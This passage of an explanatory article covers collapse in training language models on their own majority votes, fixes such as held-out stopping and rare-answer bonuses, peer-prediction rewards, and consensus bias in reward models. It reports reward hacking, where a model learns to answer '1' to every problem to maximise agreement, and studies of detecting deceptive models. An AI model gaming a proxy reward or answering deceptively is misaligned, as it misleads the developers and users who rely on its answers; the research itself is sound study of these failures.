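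On DAPO, a collection of 17,398 difficult problems, the accuracy of the model trained on its own votes peaked after about 400 to 600 updates and then fell sharply. When the model was trained with known solutions instead, accuracy kept rising. By update 1,200, the model trained on its own votes answered "1" to every problem, along with some incoherent text. Its reward had jumped just as its accuracy collapsed, because a model that always answers "1" always agrees with itself. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, also collapsed on DAPO.

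The table above doesn't predict this, because it shows each question moving towards its own most common answer. Once all the samples for a question agree, they earn the same reward, so A is zero for each and the question stops changing the model. Training on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 may have avoided collapse because the votes settled quickly and left little to learn from.

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base for 600 updates on random subsets of the DAPO problems. Training remained stable with 32 or 128 problems, but with 512 or more, the model's reward rose while its accuracy fell. They also tuned the settings for stability and trained for longer on the full collection. Even with the best combination of settings, training collapsed after about 1,000 updates, or four passes through the problems.

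The starting model also matters. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B failed by update 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by update 200. A version of the Qwen model that had more training beforehand gave correct rewards more than 80 percent of the time throughout the run.

### Why more questions can make it worse

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) explains the effect of the number of questions through the parameters the questions share. Some parameters mostly affect the answer to one question, while others shift all answers in the same direction, such as towards a favourite number. With N questions, each question's own parameters get only 1/N of the training, but every question trains the shared ones.

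Ding's simplest model has two possible answers, plus and minus, and three samples per question. If the model says "plus" with probability p, training pushes that question towards "plus" with an average strength of

p × (1 − p) × (2p − 1).

A negative result is a push towards "minus". Suppose p is 60 percent for half of the questions and 40 percent for the rest. The pushes are +0.048 and −0.048, so they cancel out in the shared parameters. If chance then raises every p by 2 percentage points, the pushes become +0.057 and −0.039. On balance, they move the shared parameters further towards "plus", which adds to the chance increase.

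When the model is more certain, a chance shift shared by all the questions shrinks instead of growing. If p is 90 percent for half of the questions and 10 percent for the rest, and chance raises both by a point, the pushes become +0.067 and −0.076, so the net push is downward. Shifts start to shrink once the model gives its preferred answer about 79 percent of the time. With more questions, each one takes longer to reach that level, which leaves more time for a shared habit to dominate.

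In one set of simulations, the threshold was about 536 questions. It is near the range in He and colleagues' experiments only by coincidence. The threshold depends on how strongly the questions affect each other, and other settings gave thresholds from 60 to 8,740.

Ding also trained a small neural network to compare sums of digits. A version without the shared habit never collapsed, and restoring the habit made it collapse again. This is good evidence that the habit causes the collapse, at least in a small network. The theory was less good at predicting individual cases. Its most detailed forecast, made before training, correctly predicted whether a network would collapse 71 percent of the time, and the trained networks collapsed more often than it predicted.

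### Delaying the collapse

Developers can stop training before accuracy falls, but they need some known answers to tell when to stop. Shafayat and colleagues held back 1 percent of the DAPO problems, about 174, and used their solutions to choose the stopping point. Accuracy on the other tests was close to its peak at that point. The held-back problems work like gold questions, except that they are used to choose when to stop and don't affect the rewards.

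A second approach keeps the labels fixed. Shafayat and colleagues stored the starting model's majority answer to each problem and used those answers as labels throughout training. This was more stable and reached similar accuracy. The model could no longer raise its reward by shifting the majority answer along with its own, but any mistakes in the stored answers remained. *Co-rewarding* (2025) also separates the reward from the model being trained, and compares answers across different views of the same data.

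Choosing easier problems also helped. When Shafayat and colleagues trained only on the third of the DAPO dataset where the starting model's answers agreed most often, the model didn't collapse within three passes. This selection doesn't require known answers, but a developer who trains only on these problems gives up the hard ones, where the model most needs to improve.

Lin and colleagues look for an earlier warning by tracking how often the majority answer to each problem changes between updates. In their experiments, these changes became less frequent before accuracy fell. While the majority answer is still changing, their method, TTRL-Guard, reduces the reward for it and gives a small reward to other answers with at least a quarter of the votes. In the example with 50, 40 and 10 percent, the right answer would receive this small reward. Once a contested vote has settled, the method often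 skips the problem.

For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this raised accuracy on AIME 2025 from 15.6 percent under ordinary majority training to 24.1 percent. For the weakest model, it reduced the share of degraded problems from 60 to 28 percent. But a vote looks much the same whether it settles on a right or wrong answer, so the method can only slow training where a mistake seems likely.

Another option is a bonus for rare answers, loosely similar to the peer truth serum. Suppose 31 of 32 samples agree. Each of the 31 gets a reward of 1 for matching the majority, and every sample also gets a bonus of c × ln(1 / share), where share is the fraction of samples with the same answer. The minority sample then gets a larger total reward than the others if c is above 1 / ln 31, or about 0.29. Hwang and Hwang (2026) show in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* that, with groups of G samples, c must exceed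 1 / log(G − 1) to prevent collapse. It must be two or three times larger if the software adds the bonus after dividing the rewards by their standard deviation instead of before.

On MATH-500, such a bonus prevented collapse and made it more likely that at least one of 32 answers was right, but it lowered the accuracy of a single answer. Hwang and Hwang prove that a bonus that treats all answers alike can't change their order, so the wrong answer in the 50–40–10 example would stay in front. The bonus keeps the right answer available, but selecting it requires another method.

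Wang and colleagues likewise accept that they can't detect when the majority is wrong. Their method makes smaller updates when a vote is close, and it matched or beat the best alternative in 24 of 30 comparisons.

He and colleagues consider outside checks more promising, such as running code against tests or verifying a proof with a proof checker. They also tried a weaker check on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines numbers to reach a target. The model judged its own solutions in a separate step, and judging a solution is easier than finding one. One version improved from just over 60 percent accuracy to over 80 percent. The rewards became less accurate around update 200 and then recovered. This is encouraging, but Countdown solutions are unusually easy to check.

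### Goodhart's law in training and in crowd work

Agreement is a proxy reward, which developers use because they can measure it, while what they want is correct answers. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model scores well on a proxy without achieving the goal it stands for. The economist Charles Goodhart described the wider problem in 1975, observing that statistical regularities tend to break down once policymakers use them for control. The popular form of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

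Matching answers from two honest workers are usually right, and the answers that a language model gives most consistently are right more often than its other answers. But agreement stops being a good measure of accuracy once it is rewarded, because workers can get the full reward by all answering "no weapon" every time, and a model can get it by always answering "1".

Workers and models come to game rewards for agreement in different ways. A worker may answer without looking at the photo to save effort, or drop an unusual answer because other workers probably won't give it. A model has no wage to protect and doesn't have to reason about its other samples. Training raises the probability of whatever earned a reward, and a habit that produces agreement on every question is rewarded every time. Making the task less tiring might lead fewer workers to cheat, but it wouldn't stop a model from learning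 such a habit.

Workers also need a way to settle on the same answer, and a requester can make that harder by pairing them at random or shuffling the options. Samples from one model come from the same parameters, so an update that makes "1" more likely does so for every sample, regardless of how they are paired.

For the same reason, 64 samples from one model are much less useful than answers from 64 workers. The samples show very precisely which answer the model prefers, but they all share its misconceptions, unlike answers from workers who don't copy each other.

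The damage can also last longer in a model than in a worker. A worker who says "Florida" for the bonus still knows the answer is Maine, and can say so when the payment changes. Training can make the right answer so rare that it no longer appears among the model's samples, so a better reward introduced later has no correct answers to reinforce.

### Rewards borrowed from peer prediction

The peer-prediction methods described earlier avoid rewarding a fixed answer by paying for information instead of agreement. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply the idea to language models that answer in free text. They give a model one of three roles:

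1. The source writes the answer that the software is scoring.
2. The target independently answers the same question.
3. The expert, which may be a much smaller model, estimates the probability of the target's answer before and after reading the source's.

The source earns

ln Pr(target's answer | source's answer) − ln Pr(target's answer).

If the expert first gives the target's answer a probability of 20 percent and raises it to 60 percent after reading the source's answer, the source earns ln 3, or about 1.1. An answer that leaves the expert's probability unchanged earns zero. If the expert's probabilities are right, the average score equals the mutual information between the two answers.

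Qiu and colleagues prove that if all the models share the same prior, honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives any model a higher reward. If priors differ, honesty is still approximately an equilibrium when there are many participants and experts whose priors come from the same population.

The proof also requires the expert's predictions to reflect how the participants tend to answer. Suppose the source and target have both developed a habit of answering "1", but the expert's predictions don't account for it. The expert gives the target a 10 percent probability of answering "1" at first and 90 percent after seeing the source's answer. The source then receives a reward of ln 9, or about 2.2, for an answer that contains no information about the question. If the expert had learned the habit, it would give "1" a high probability from the start, and the reward would be close to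 zero. A developer who keeps the expert fixed while the other models train could therefore end up rewarding them again for agreeing on an answer regardless of the question.

In the training experiment, the participants were four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, and earlier training had made the answers deceptive. Qiu and colleagues sorted the answers by score and trained a model to prefer the high-scoring ones, using 120,000 pairs. This restored most of the lost truthfulness, even when the expert had only 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth of the model's size.

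Models asked to judge a deceptive model's answers did worse than random guessing when that model was 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still identified deceptive models when the size gap was more than a hundredfold.

These results are promising, but the model was trained on pairs prepared beforehand, so it couldn't keep adapting its answers to the score. Majority training looked good for hundreds of updates before it collapsed. Copies of one model may also make the same honest mistakes, and a shared mistake helps the expert predict the target as much as a shared correct answer does.

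*Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (2024) uses nearly the same score to evaluate written judgements. It measures how much a candidate's response helps a language model predict a reference response. The probability of the reference is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If a reference has two tokens, and reading the candidate's response raises their probabilities from 10 and 20 percent to 30 and 50 percent, the probability of the whole reference rises from 2 to 15 percent. The score is the natural log of this 7.5-fold increase, or about 2.0. The paper proves that the approach works under certain assumptions even if the reference is not a gold standard. The score depends on the accuracy of the language model's probabilities, so a response that exploits errors in them could score too well.

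### A guard against giving everything one label

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) looks for labels that fit together across a set of questions, instead of voting on each question separately. The large-scale version of its method starts with the model's own labels and splits the data into several parts. It then trains the model on all the parts but one, has it relabel the part left out, and repeats this for each part. The method keeps labels that the model can predict from the others, a property the paper calls mutual predictability.

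Giving every item the same label would make the labels perfectly predictable. To guard against this, the method also repairs labels that contradict each other. For example, "answer A is better than answer B" and "answer B is better than answer A" can't both be true. If a model labels every such comparison "true", its labels contradict each other whenever the data contains both statements, and the software replaces them with the most probable consistent labels.

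How well the guard works depends on its rules. If they only forbid labelling two different answers to a maths problem "correct", the model could still label every answer "incorrect". If they require exactly one of two opposite statements to be true, the model can't give every statement the same label. But a model that always prefers the longer answer would still be predictable and consistent, like workers who judge photos by their brightness.

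The model's earlier training makes such a shortcut less likely. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation of why methods of this kind can match training on correct labels. They favour sets of answers that are jointly probable under a pretrained model, which has already learned from a very large amount of text. The paper therefore describes the overall process as semi-supervised. If the model learned a misconception from that text, the most coherent set of labels may contain it.

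### Human consensus in reward models

Companies that buy preference labels use them to train a reward model, then train a chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If the workers' labels lean towards the consensus, the reward model learns from that bias.

In the standard kind of reward model, the difference between two answers' scores depends on the share p of labels that favour the first:

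ln(p / (1 − p)).

If 60 percent of people prefer the first answer, the difference in reward should be 0.41. If the company collects five independent labels for each pair and keeps only the most common one, the majority favours the more popular kind of answer in about 68 percent of pairs with this 60–40 split, and the difference rises to 0.77. With 25 labels per pair, it rises to about 1.7, so the reward model treats a mild preference as a strong one.

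A company can avoid this by training on every worker's label separately, but that doesn't recover opinions that workers never reported. If paying for agreement leads a quarter of the minority to switch sides, 70 percent of the individual labels favour the first answer and the difference is 0.85, about twice what it should be.

Studies support parts of this account. In the candy game, some workers changed their answers to match others when they were paid for agreeing, and annotators who saw a model's suggestions moved their labels towards them. But none of the studies described here traced how labels from workers paid for agreement affected a reward model and then a chatbot's answers, so the size of the effect is unknown. To measure it, researchers could have two groups compare the same answers, paying one for agreement and the other a flat fee. They could then train a reward model on each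 set of labels and test both models against the preferences of people who had no reason to agree.
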